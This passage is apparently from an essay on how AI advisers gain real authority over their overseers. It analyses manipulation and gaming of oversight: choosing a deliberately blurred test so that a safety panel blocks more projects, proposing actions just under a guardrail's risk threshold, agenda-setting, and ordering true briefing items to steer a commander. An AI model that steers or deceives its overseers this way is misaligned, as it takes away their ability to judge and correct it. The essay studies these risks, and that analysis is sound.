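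If the boss learns what each project offers, she picks the one that suits her, whatever the subordinate says. If only the subordinate learns this, he recommends the one that suits him. The boss can refuse, but she gains nothing by refusing, and choosing a project herself might be disastrous. So she approves his recommendation, as long as his preferred project benefits her on average.

Suppose a minister decides on a hundred peacekeeping deployments a year. Her own staff identify the best option in 10 of them. An AI adviser identifies the best option 95 per cent of the time, and the plan it favours is also the best one for the minister in 70 per cent of cases. She decides those 10 on her own knowledge. In 95 per cent of the other 90, which is about 86, she signs what the AI recommends. The AI never disobeys her, but in about 26 of those 86 she would have chosen differently if she had known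 what it knew.

An AI adviser gets less scrutiny as it improves. Suppose the minister's best plan is worth 100 to her, and the AI identifies the options 95 per cent of the time and favours that plan in 70 per cent of cases. Relying on the AI is then worth 0.95 × 0.7 × 100 = 66.5, so finding out for herself would gain her 33.5. If those rates rise to 99 and 95 per cent, relying on the AI is worth about 94, and finding out for herself gains her only about 6. She could then reasonably cut back her staff, but few people would be left to notice if the AI's aims later changed.

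Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency also move real authority to the subordinate. A boss with too many subordinates has little time to learn about any one project, and when a decision is urgent, she approves the subordinate's proposal after a cursory look. Someone warned that a truce will fail by the weekend likewise has little time to check the warning. Several bosses who share the benefits of a project may check it no better than one would, because each can leave the checking to the others.

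In a company, a boss who seldom interferes encourages her staff to show initiative. An AI adviser presumably doesn't need that encouragement, so this is a weaker reason to leave it alone.

The loss of control does no harm when the two sides want the same thing. The boss also loses less control if she can verify evidence and some of the possible projects would hurt her, because she can then refuse to sign until the subordinate has ruled those out. He may not volunteer more than that, because in the model a subordinate whose aims differ enough from the boss's does better by withholding information that would help her investigate. The boss also has nobody else to ask. A second adviser who knew as much but wanted something different could tell the minister about many of those 26 deployments.

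### Choosing the test

An adviser can also shape a decision by choosing what the decision maker finds out. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information. The standard model assumes an audience that reasons perfectly and knows exactly what the persuader is doing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates the model with a prosecutor and a judge, but the same numbers apply equally well to a panel that decides which AI projects to block.

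Everyone agrees that 30 per cent of projects are dangerous, but nobody knows which. The panel blocks any project that is at least 50 per cent likely to be dangerous. An adviser wants the panel to block as many projects as possible. The adviser can choose any test, but it must announce the test beforehand and report every result truthfully.

Without a test, the panel blocks nothing, because each project has a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous and the panel blocks only at 50 per cent or above. With a perfect test, it blocks the 30 dangerous projects in every 100. An adviser that wants more projects blocked can choose a less accurate test, one that flags every dangerous project and three-sevenths of the safe ones. Of 100 projects, this test flags the 30 dangerous ones and 30 of the 70 safe ones. A flagged project therefore has exactly a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous, and the panel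 blocks all 60, even though it knows that 70 of the 100 projects are safe and knows why the adviser chose the test.

No test can get more than 60 blocked. At least half of the blocked projects must be dangerous, or the panel would have let them through, and there are only 30 dangerous projects. Put in terms of belief, what the panel thinks after the test has to average out to what it thought before. After this test, it gives 40 per cent of projects no chance of being dangerous and the other 60 per cent an even chance, and

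0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

For other panels, the largest share of projects the adviser can get blocked is 0.3 divided by the panel's threshold, so a panel that blocked only at 75 per cent or more would block at most 40 projects. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating would gain the adviser more, so even by lying, the adviser could not get the original panel to block more than 60 projects if that panel reasons correctly.

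If the panel considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, the test leaves it no better off. Without the test, it would have approved everything and been right about the 70 safe projects. With the test, it correctly blocks 30 projects and correctly approves 40, so it is again right about 70. The adviser has replaced 30 dangerous approvals with 30 needless bans. An adviser with the opposite aim, such as one working for the developers, would not run a test, and all 30 dangerous projects would go ahead.

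An AI used for oversight could in effect decide the outcome if it reports only "flagged" or "clear" and someone with a stake in the result sets the threshold between them. The panel would learn more from the percentages behind the labels.

The result is fragile in some ways because the flagged projects sit exactly on the threshold, so a small amount of independent evidence can move them. Suppose the panel runs its own crude check on each flagged project, and the check is right only 60 per cent of the time. A "safe" result lowers the chance of danger from 50 to 40 per cent, and the panel releases the project. This happens with half of the flagged projects, so the panel blocks 30 projects instead of 60. An adviser that knew about the check would use a stricter test, but even its best test would get only 50 blocked. A rival adviser who wanted approvals could also get them easily, since the slightest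 evidence of safety releases a flagged project.

The adviser must also know the panel well. Robertson studies a judge who dreads convicting the innocent and finds that persuasion still works, but only if the prosecutor does not underestimate that dread. If our panel blocked at 55 per cent while the adviser believed it blocked at 50, the same test would never lead it to block anything. In *Bayesian persuasion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli applies the model to persuasive AI and doubts that anyone could list the possible states of the world in most real cases. A panel considering a single yes-or-no danger fits the model better than most cases do, because there are only two states to list.

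If the adviser wants only dangerous projects blocked, it will choose the perfect test and the problem disappears. Merely bringing the adviser's aims closer to its audience's is less reliable. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that doing so can make the adviser's best test either more or less informative. The test can become less informative because an adviser whose audience already leans its way can reveal less and still persuade it.

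### Choosing the proposal

Whoever writes the proposals has power over the panel, even if the panel knows everything. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) describes an official, such as a school superintendent, who puts a budget to the voters. The voters can only accept or reject it, and if they reject it, a fallback set by law applies.

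Suppose there are currently no drone flights over the truce line. The panel would like 4 a day, and the AI that drafts the proposals has been set up in a way that favours 10. If the panel dislikes too many flights as much as too few, it judges a proposal by its distance from 4. Zero and 8 are equally far from 4, so the panel will accept anything up to 8 (assuming it says yes when indifferent). The AI therefore proposes 8, which is twice what the panel wanted and which the panel likes no better than having no flights.

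The worse the fallback, the more the proposer can get. The panel would reject anything above 6 flights a day if it already had 2, and any increase at all if it already had 4. Romer and Rosenthal reach what they call a "seemingly perverse" conclusion that voters may be better off if the official can raise some tax without asking them, because the official can then no longer threaten them with having no schools. In Oregon, one of their examples, each school district's fallback budget depended on what it had spent around 1916. The equivalent for an office that relies on AI is to keep enough people and equipment to manage tolerably without the proposed plan.

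A guardrail can itself be influenced in this way. If it can only block actions, the AI agent it watches decides what to propose. A guardrail that blocks any action with a predicted risk of harm of 5 per cent or more must accept one at 4.9 per cent, even if a good alternative would carry a risk of 1 per cent and the agent never proposes it.

The result depends on the proposer's monopoly. If the panel can amend the proposal, or ask for others, it can get its 4 flights. If rivals compete to have their own proposals chosen, they will undercut each other until they reach 4. But two proposers that care only about getting as many flights as possible have no reason to undercut each other, so buying a second copy of the same AI would not help. The proposer must also know what the panel wants, since the panel would reject a proposal of 9 and there would be no flights. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter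 Model*, says that the model imposes "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Lupia (1992) relaxed the model by studying referendums in which voters are unsure what the proposer wants but can look to credible endorsements. A panel could similarly ask which commanders and aid agencies support the 8 flights.

Letting the panel vote repeatedly, so that it can turn down a bad proposal and wait for a better one, doesn't help on a single scale, such as the number of flights. The proposer still gets 8. When several issues are open at once, repeated voting can make things much worse. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) study a proposer who offers a new policy in each round after seeing the last vote. Whatever survives the final round becomes policy. The voters foresee everything, and the proposer cannot make binding promises. Given enough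 rounds, she still gets her favourite policy if, for every other policy, there is some alternative that she and a majority both prefer.

In one of their examples, three voters choose among four policies. Z is in force at the start, and the proposer likes W best, then X, then Y, then Z.

| Voter | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| Anna | Z, W, X, Y |
| Boris | X, Y, Z, W |
| Clara | Y, Z, W, X |

All three voters, here called Anna, Boris and Clara, prefer Z to W, yet after three rounds they have W. The proposer offers Y, then X, then W, and each offer passes by two votes to one. The voters cannot keep Z, because if it were still in force in the last round, the proposer would offer Y, and Boris and Clara would accept it. Working backwards from the last round, the voters see that rejecting Y in the first round would eventually lead to X, while accepting it will lead to W. Anna and Clara prefer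 W to X, so they vote for Y.

If the panel had needed unanimity, Z would have stayed in place, because Anna would have refused to leave it. Ali and colleagues show that their condition almost always holds when policy varies in three or more ways, or when the proposer can add side payments, but not when the panel settles only one or two questions. They also cite earlier work in which negotiations with no final round severely limit the proposer. An AI that drafts one large package for a panel with a deadline is therefore in a much stronger position than one that submits recommendations one issue at a time.

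### Where a different aim could come from

All of these advisers want something that their audience does not. Prosecutors like convictions, and Romer and Rosenthal's superintendent may sincerely believe that the town should spend more on its schools. It is less obvious why an AI adviser would want more drones.

The difference may come from the question the office asked. The truce office cared about the villages but did not mention them, so a planner that faithfully pursued the stated goal worked against part of what the office wanted. The difference may also come from the supplier, as with Cotra's double agents. A company that sells drones might also supply the AI that drafts the proposals, or choose which tests the AI runs. In that case, the power lies with whoever set up the system, as the second reply to the critics holds. Or training may have produced the aim, for instance by giving false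 reports a better score.

An AI adviser without a different aim has no reason to pick a blurred test or to propose 8 flights when the panel wants 4. The minister would still sign about 86 recommendations a year that she could not judge for herself, including any that rested on honest mistakes. The AI would then greatly influence her deployments without steering any of them.

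## If a system can predict your choice, is the choice still yours?

The minister who signs recommendations she cannot judge could, in principle, learn enough to judge them. Some people think a capable enough AI would take away even that possibility, because it would foresee what she would learn and then decide. *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?* describes creating such an AI as "the last truly agentic thing humans do". It says that an AI that wished people well would still give them situations in which they had to deliberate, because they value the experience, but both the choice and its outcome would be "fake" in some sense.

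Written out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. A superintelligent AI could predict what people will do better than they could themselves.
2. It would understand people and the world well enough to bring about any outcome it wanted.
3. So whatever people chose would be what the AI had already settled on.
4. If something else has already settled what a person will choose, that person does not control the choice.
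5. So human control would be an illusion.

Step 1 doesn't establish control on its own, since an astronomer can predict an eclipse to the second without influencing it. The argument depends mostly on step 2. A reader of *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do*, Vladimir Nesov's post opposing this kind of argument, said that step 2 requires the AI to predict how a person would respond to each thing it could show them, work backwards from a chosen response, and be able to show them whatever produces it. The reader compared this to boiling a kettle, which doesn't require controlling each molecule individually.

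Suppose an AI prepares the morning briefing for a commander who must decide today whether to move his artillery. He always gives the most weight to the first item, and the AI has three items it could put first, all of them true.

| First item in the briefing | What the commander does |
|---|---|
| The other side has sent a battalion home | Leaves the guns in storage |
| A sniper killed two of his men last night | Moves the guns forward |
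| Heavy rain will close the roads | Waits a day |

An AI with this table and the goal of keeping the guns in storage will put the battalion first. But the table gives it no power over the choice if a staff officer decides the order of the items, or if the commander would leave the guns in storage whatever he read. And if the AI always puts the most important item first, it may predict exactly what he will do without steering him.

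As with the truce forecasts, even a system with perfect foresight cannot bring about a result that none of the options leads to, such as surrender. The claim that it could get "any outcome it wanted" is therefore much stronger than the claim that it predicts well. Whether anyone could fill in such a table for a real commander is a separate question.

### An AI that holds back

Several readers of the 2022 post thought that an AI might be able to determine what people do but still leave the choice to them. One asked how much "slack" its preferences would contain. An AI with no slack would arrange for you to sip your water at 10:04:22 rather than 10:04:25 if that were better by the tiniest amount, and it would treat everything else the same way. At the other extreme is an oracle with no preferences about the world beyond some narrow task. The reader thought total control was physically infeasible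 and that nobody could confidently say where between these extremes a future AI would fall.

Slack may be harder to build than it sounds, because an AI that cares about one large outcome has some reason to care about almost everything that leads to it. If its only goal is to maintain a truce, it has a reason to care when a commander drinks his water if thirst makes him slightly more likely to lose his temper. Its designers would have to make it ignore such small gains.

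Another reader imagined an AI designed to give people as much real control as possible. It could manipulate them, but its designers would have given it no motive to. It would carry out requests in the spirit they were intended and would at most ask for confirmation, even if a request would destroy the universe.

The post leaves open what it would mean for a choice to still be yours. If an AI could gently make people ask for a universe full of paperclips, it would have to treat the human skull as a boundary beyond which it had no influence. One reader thought this pointed in the right direction but objected that an AI that believed its words had no effect on people would be deluded, and nobody wants a deluded AI.

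Another suggestion was that the AI might limit its ability to predict people, out of respect for those who dislike feeling predetermined. A truce office could similarly use a system that models both armies in detail but has no information about the official who reads its reports. The system could not tailor its wording to influence her, but it also could not detect when its wording misled her.

### Predicting a decision and making it

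Nesov's own reply is that your decision remains yours even if something else predicts it. Everything you do already obeys the laws of physics, yet you still decide. Likewise, if an AI simulates you and learns what you will do, you are still the reason for your decision. Nesov compares this to a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for a machine. The machine's behavior still depends on the meaning of the original code, even if someone has since erased that code.

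If the AI shows you a formal proof that you will vote yes, you can still vote no, and the proof will turn out to be wrong. Nesov thinks such a proof could be the reason for your vote only if you deferred to proofs about yourself, which is "no way to live". However, experiments such as those in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) suggest that some people do act as they believe an AI has predicted they will.

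Critics answered that the AI does not need to show anyone the proof. Defying the AI may not help either. If a commander always does the opposite of what an AI announces, no announced prediction about him can come true, just as no forecast was correct for the peacekeepers who deployed at 50 per cent. But the AI can still make him withdraw by telling him that he will stay.

One critic accepted that the immediate cause of the action would still lie within the person, but argued that if the AI controlled the circumstances of every decision and never failed, the person's decisions would in practice serve the AI's goals. Nesov replied that under manipulation this strong, "you" are no longer present and something else is acting in your place. Making this precise would require an account of which influences a person can take in without being warped by them. The critic asked what exactly had gone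 missing, since a person who parrots a cult leader can stop obeying and "reappear".

Nesov seems right about prediction but less convincing about manipulation. Nobody has replaced the commander who reads the true statement that the battalion is departing. He responds sensibly, yet the guns are still where the AI wanted them.

### What philosophers say about free will

Philosophers have long debated a similar problem in which physics takes the place of the AI. Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Compatibilists think people can have free will even if determinism is true. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) cites a survey in which almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists.

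On List's account, you have free will if you act on your own goals and beliefs, have alternatives to choose from, and do what you do because you intend to. For example, you raise your arm in a committee vote because you mean to vote yes, and would have kept it down otherwise. A free choice can still be predictable. List dislikes alcohol and orders a soft drink at every restaurant, so his friends can predict his order, but he still chooses it. The commander appears to meet all three conditions, even though the AI chose his first item to get the result.

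In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people can be responsible for an action even when they had no alternative. In his example, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004), Jones has decided to shoot Smith. Black also wants Smith shot, and has secretly arranged to manipulate Jones into doing it if he wavers. Jones never wavers, so Black does nothing. Jones seems fully responsible, although he could not have done otherwise.

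An oversight system could be in Black's position. Suppose an AI would block any order that broke the truce, and a commander, for his own reasons, never gives such an order. He deserves credit for keeping the peace, even though the AI had already guaranteed it. In the philosopher John Martin Fischer's terms, the commander has "guidance control", which shows in how he actually acts, but he lacks "regulative control" over the truce because he could not have ended it.

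Other philosophers use examples of manipulation to argue against compatibilism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* describes Derk Pereboom's version of the argument, which has four cases. In each, a woman commits murder while meeting the usual compatibilist conditions for free will.

1. Manipulators stimulate her brain directly and cause each of her decisions from moment to moment.
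2. They programmed her psychology long before, and she lived a seemingly normal life until the murder.
3. Her community indoctrinated her heavily throughout childhood and youth.
4. She grew up normally, in a world where determinism is true.

Pereboom thinks the agent is clearly not responsible in case 1, and that no case differs from the one before it in any way that affects responsibility. He concludes that she is not responsible in case 4 either, and that neither is anyone else in a deterministic world.

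Some compatibilists accept that the cases are alike and draw the opposite conclusion. Frankfurt held that if a manipulator gives someone a new character, that person is responsible for what the character leads to, since circumstances beyond our control shape all of us. Others look for a relevant difference between the cases, often in the person's history. On this view, a choice may count as free only if it came about in the right way, just as a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. Demetriou (2010) influentially attacked the argument in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, and Pereboom later weakened it in response. Matheson (2015) argues in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* that this change was unnecessary.

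This debate supports fears about AI less than one might expect. If Pereboom is right and the world is deterministic, nobody's choices were free to begin with, so AI cannot take that freedom away. If Frankfurt is right, even manipulation does not necessarily remove freedom. AI poses a special threat to free will only if some ways of causing a choice remove freedom while ordinary ways leave it intact. A single briefing that leads with a true and relevant item seems close to an ordinary influence, but ten years of briefings chosen to make a commander fearful would look more like the indoctrination in case 3.

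Most people seem to distinguish prediction from manipulation. In *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014) described future brain scans that could predict every decision perfectly. Most participants still thought the people in these stories had free will, except when the technology could also manipulate them.

Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, repeated the experiment and analysed answers from 102 people. Of those who read that neuroscientists had correctly predicted Jill's vote for governor, 94 per cent said she had voted freely. Everyone who read that the neuroscientists had manipulated her vote said she had not. But 69 per cent of those who called the predicted vote free also thought Jill could have voted differently after the brain activity that predicted it, and 84 per cent thought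 she could still have changed her mind. Many apparently imagined that she could defy the prediction, which the story ruled out. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of how people judge perfect prediction, although this problem doesn't affect the unanimous answer about manipulation.

### When your choices stop making a difference

A choice can be your own and still have no effect on the outcome. In *Free to Optimize*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose goal is for you to have at least a million dollars. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 by yourself, so it gives you only the missing $250. On one view, you made nearly all the money, but on another, your efforts made no difference. If you were going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given you the full million.

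The table compares this AI with one that gives everybody a million dollars regardless.

| What you earn yourself | Total if the AI tops you up | Total if the AI always gives $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The flat gift is 4,000 times as large as the $250, but it leaves you with more control because every dollar you earn adds a dollar to the total. Defenders of the other view can point out that once the AI has handed over the $250 and gone, you would be poor if you stopped working. The two sides disagree about whether to treat the $250 as fixed or as an amount that would have been different if you were a different sort of person.

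One reader suggested looking at what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less hard, and another at whether the final outcome would have changed in proportion to your effort. This is a useful test for oversight. Suppose an AI adjusts its advice so that 15 out of every 100 truces collapse, however well or badly the mediators work. Nobody has deceived or overruled the mediators, but their work has no effect on the number of truces saved.

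Yudkowsky notes that human helpers rarely have this effect, because they cannot foresee enough to remove every way your actions matter. Even so, some children of very rich parents stop trying because they know the money will be there.

### An adviser that has to say something

Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) describes a situation in which an AI cannot leave people's choices alone, contrary to what the replies so far assume. "Corrigibility" here means roughly being helpful to users while keeping them in control. An ageing billionaire, deciding how to divide his fortune among his grandnephews, asks his valet for the family photo albums. He has no time to look through them all, so the pictures on top will influence his judgement. Putting one grandnephew's best pictures on top would be manipulation, and the valet should bring a representative selection instead.

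But suppose the valet is an AI that can predict how each selection would affect the billionaire's will, and that three equally representative selections would each lead the billionaire to favour a different nephew. A human valet would pick one without knowing this, but the AI would have to bring a selection knowing which nephew would benefit.

In Armstrong's harder version, the billionaire leaves his money to charity. He has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good and asks the valet to teach him. The valet could stress low administrative costs, tell moving stories, or talk about animals. All of these would fit the billionaire's present values, and each could leave him with different ones.

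If the AI stayed silent, the billionaire would write his will from memory, and the AI would foresee that result too. If it decides case by case when to stay silent, it can steer the outcome by withholding answers as well as by giving them. Always refusing certain questions would prevent this, but a system that refuses to say whether an attack is coming is useless for oversight. The AI could explain that it cannot answer without deciding the matter for him, but that explanation would also affect what he did next.

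A fixed rule, such as choosing photographs at random, would stop the AI from choosing between the wills. It would also let chance decide who inherits, as Virginia's officials did with their tied election. Armstrong similarly says that his own partial remedies, such as making an AI indifferent to certain effects on people, would at best turn its influence into a "random walk" instead of a push towards a goal.

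Yudkowsky is more hopeful about rules. Courts that follow precedent may miss the best ruling in a case, but people know what to expect and can plan around it. People don't pray to gravity to ignore their aeroplanes, because they know it makes no exceptions. An AI might similarly help by giving the world better rules, stable and simple enough for people to use for their own purposes, and otherwise not interfering. One reader doubted that such rules could stay simple. If applying them took intelligence, people would again be living under a mind they did not understand. Yudkowsky concedes that modern law already fails this standard, since nobody can know all the regulations.

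The natural rule for a forecasting system is to report its best estimate. This rule determines the forecast when only one would be correct, but not in the case of the nervous armies, where any of three forecasts would be correct. Someone also has to choose the rule, and if the AI chooses it after predicting what each rule would lead to, it has the same power as before.

The remaining option is to ask the billionaire. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested in the discussion of Armstrong's post that users could ask an AI what it was trying to achieve in a conversation. If it said it was trying to change their beliefs in a way they did not endorse, they could tell it to stop. If it lied, further questions would probably expose inconsistencies, unless it made up an elaborate set of lies, which would be a much more blatant failure. Armstrong replied that an AI could truthfully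 say it was helping the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities, and that it is easy to mislead people with true answers.

Wei Dai, another participant, described an AI that is completely honest but slightly wrong about moral philosophy. It offers to explain the arguments for some value, answers every question truthfully, and persuades the user of something false. If the AI follows the user's current values, nothing corrects the mistake. Christiano agreed that it should defer to the user's current values and said he wanted it to influence people's values in the way they wanted. He did not expect it to eliminate moral error. He also thought that compulsory schooling, new kinds of work and declining religion may have changed people's values against their wishes more than AI will.

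Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, suggested that the AI could tell the billionaire about all the ways it might persuade him and ask which he would endorse. This would be better, but the AI would still have to decide how to describe each option. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines the general problem by comparing eight definitions of what an AI should do for people whose preferences it can change. Each definition either tended to permit unwanted influence or made the AI too cautious.

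A truce office is in a better position than the billionaire because it usually knows what it wants before it asks. If an AI found that a forecast of either 15 or 85 per cent would prove correct if announced, it could show the office both, and the office would presumably publish 15. The office would then be steering the outcome, and the commanders, whose decisions about the guns depend on the published number, would have had no part in choosing that number.

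## How well can AI forecast human affairs?

The forecasting office in the nervous armies example can steer events by choosing between publishing 15 and 85 per cent only if someone knows what each number would lead to. More generally, a forecasting system can steer events only as far ahead as it can distinguish the effects of its possible answers.

Suppose a low forecast makes fighting next month 25 percentage points less likely than a high one does. Over a year, elections, harvests and accidents shrink the difference to 3 points. If the system's estimate of the chance of fighting after each forecast is typically off by 5 points, and the two errors are unrelated, it will almost always pick the forecast that makes fighting less likely next month. For next year, it will pick the right one about two times in three, which is not much better than chance.

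### Forecasting an event and forecasting an effect

A system can forecast events very well without modelling how its forecasts affect them. Suppose half of all truces are between bitter enemies and collapse 60 per cent of the time, while the other half collapse 10 per cent of the time, whatever anyone publishes. An office publishes accurate forecasts of 60 per cent for the first group and 10 per cent for the second. Truces with the high forecast collapse six times as often as the others. A system that wrongly treated the forecasts as the cause of this difference would predict that publishing 10 per cent instead of 60 would save 50 in every hundred truces. But if it published 10 per cent for truces between bitter enemies, 60 in every hundred would still collapse.

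*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives an example in which a bad economy in 2026 helps the Democrats win that year's elections and then continues into 2027. A forecaster could correctly say that the 2027 economy is more likely to be bad if the Democrats win, even if their victory does no harm. Someone deciding how to vote needs to know what effect a Democratic victory would have on the economy, and a system that steers outcomes similarly needs to know the effects of its actions.

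Forecasting how an answer would change events is usually harder than forecasting the events themselves, because nobody sees what would have happened after a different answer. But it can be easier. A doctor may have no idea whether a patient will live and still know that penicillin improves the odds, because any misjudgment about the patient affects the forecasts with and without penicillin and largely cancels out when they are compared. A system's record of forecasting events, whether mediocre or excellent, therefore doesn't prove whether it could steer them.

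### AI against experts and markets

Most of the evidence concerns events. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported an error of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters, on a version of the Brier score. It also cited two earlier guesses about how long AI would take to catch up, 10 to 15 years from the statistician Nate Silver and one or two years from the economist Tyler Cowen.

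Cowen's guess looks better so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines several models' forecasts.

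ForecastBench uses two kinds of question. Computers generate some of them from regular data, such as share prices and counts of violent incidents, and AI had matched the superforecasters on these by May. The rest come from prediction markets and similar platforms and often concern one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters on those too. But forecasters can see the market's current price for these questions, and no forecaster has demonstrably beaten it.

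Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the benchmark compares new AI systems with forecasts that people made in 2024. In the spring, its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) had put the error on market questions at 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI. The firm has an obvious interest in the result, but its objection to the old forecasts is fair. The Institute itself warns that its statistical adjustment for them grows less reliable with time.

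The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by giving professional forecasters and AI bots the same new questions. In spring 2026, it compared ten professionals with the ten best bots on 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bot team's average score in each contest. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

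| Contest | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Chance could easily explain the small gaps in 2026. In the spring, the bots did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and better on numerical ones, although there were few questions of each type. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still outranked every bot.

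*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in an open Metaculus contest that August. De Neufville, who works with one of the competing AI firms, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

Markets may still have an advantage over models that simply answer a question. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average forecast of a group of language models had about twice the Brier score, a measure of error, of a prediction market. It attributes the gap to traders pooling scattered knowledge as they respond to one another. Much of the knowledge that matters to a truce is scattered among villagers, drivers and junior officers who may never have written it down.

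These results cover fairly short periods. The spring questions on Metaculus all resolved between January and May, and a system can enter ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after submitting its forecasts. AI now roughly equals the best human forecasters over such periods, so claiming that AI forecasts worse than people do is no longer a valid reply to critics. But the best human forecasters have never been able to foresee everything, and an AI that matches them can't either.

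Forecasters are weak on some subjects, including AI itself. Alexander notes that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated its progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year. It had solved one by September. A coalition that relied on forecasts to judge which AI projects were becoming dangerous would need them to be much more accurate.

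### Predicting people and experiments

To steer a commander, a system would have to predict how that particular person responds. Earlier attempts to predict individual lives went badly. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes for American children and their families when the children were 15, using thousands of facts about each family collected from the child's birth to age 9. The best models explained only about a fifth of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and about a twentieth of the variation in outcomes such as eviction. A simple model that used four facts did almost as well.

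Language models have done better at predicting what people say in surveys. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes earlier work in which researchers built AI agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The agents reproduced these people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. If someone repeated 80 per cent of their own answers, for example, the agent would get about 68 per cent right. This is impressive, but the people had told the interviewer about themselves at length, and answering a survey has far less serious consequences than moving artillery.

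Group averages are easier to predict because individual quirks tend to cancel out. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The correlation between its predicted effects and the real ones was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking and proportion. Human forecasters did no better. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues found that training models on 2.9 million individual responses improved their predictions, even for studies the models had never seen.

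AI predicts average effects better than it predicts how those effects vary with circumstances. *The AI interviewer* cites an attempt to reproduce 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, which recovered 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions. An interaction is an effect that depends on something else, as when a reassuring message calms confident officers but alarms suspicious ones. A system that tailors its answers to its readers relies on predicting such interactions. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a test on field experiments in which GPT-4 chose the right outcome about 78 per cent of the time but did worse on studies outside the West, where many truces are in place.

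Newer models can also estimate how large an effect will be. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave them the published plans of economic studies, nearly all randomised trials, and compared their forecasts with results released after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. For adult height, an error of that size would be about four millimetres.

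The effects in these studies were also mostly small, so always predicting no effect would often be close. That approach had an average squared error of 0.040, compared with 0.021 for Astra. Cutting the error by nearly half is a real achievement, but many results would still have been surprising. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, the ranges meant to contain 80 per cent of results contained between 75 and 83 per cent.

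This is the strongest evidence that AI can forecast the effects of interventions, and not only events, because randomised trials measure those effects. Vivalt cautions that studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast. The trials also measure averages over many people, whereas a truce may depend on two commanders and how they react to each other.

### Asking what would happen if

According to Alexander, however, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought AI was still behind top superforecasters and expected gradual improvement. Alexander describes a possible remedy: forecast every combination of the relevant circumstances, then compare cases that differ only in the action. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a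 person to forecast but not for an AI.

Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, tested models that forecast a series of numbers, such as sales, and let the user enter a planned future path for something like price. The models had learned from data in which nobody intervened, so their forecasts could reflect association rather than cause and effect. Bai built pairs of artificial worlds that looked identical in such data but had different causes. When enough information was available to identify the true effect, a standard statistical method recovered all of the difference between the worlds. The models Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 recovered 75 per cent and 34 per cent of it, respectively.

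The models' internal states nevertheless contained much of the information that was missing from their forecasts. Further training closed more than half the gap and made ordinary forecasts only 1 to 3 per cent worse. Poor causal forecasting in current systems may therefore be fairly easy to fix.

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested 24 language models on simulated worlds. They paused a city-building game, a strategy game and an epidemic simulation, gave the models a written report on each situation, and then ran each simulation forward 1,000 times from the same point to find the true probabilities.

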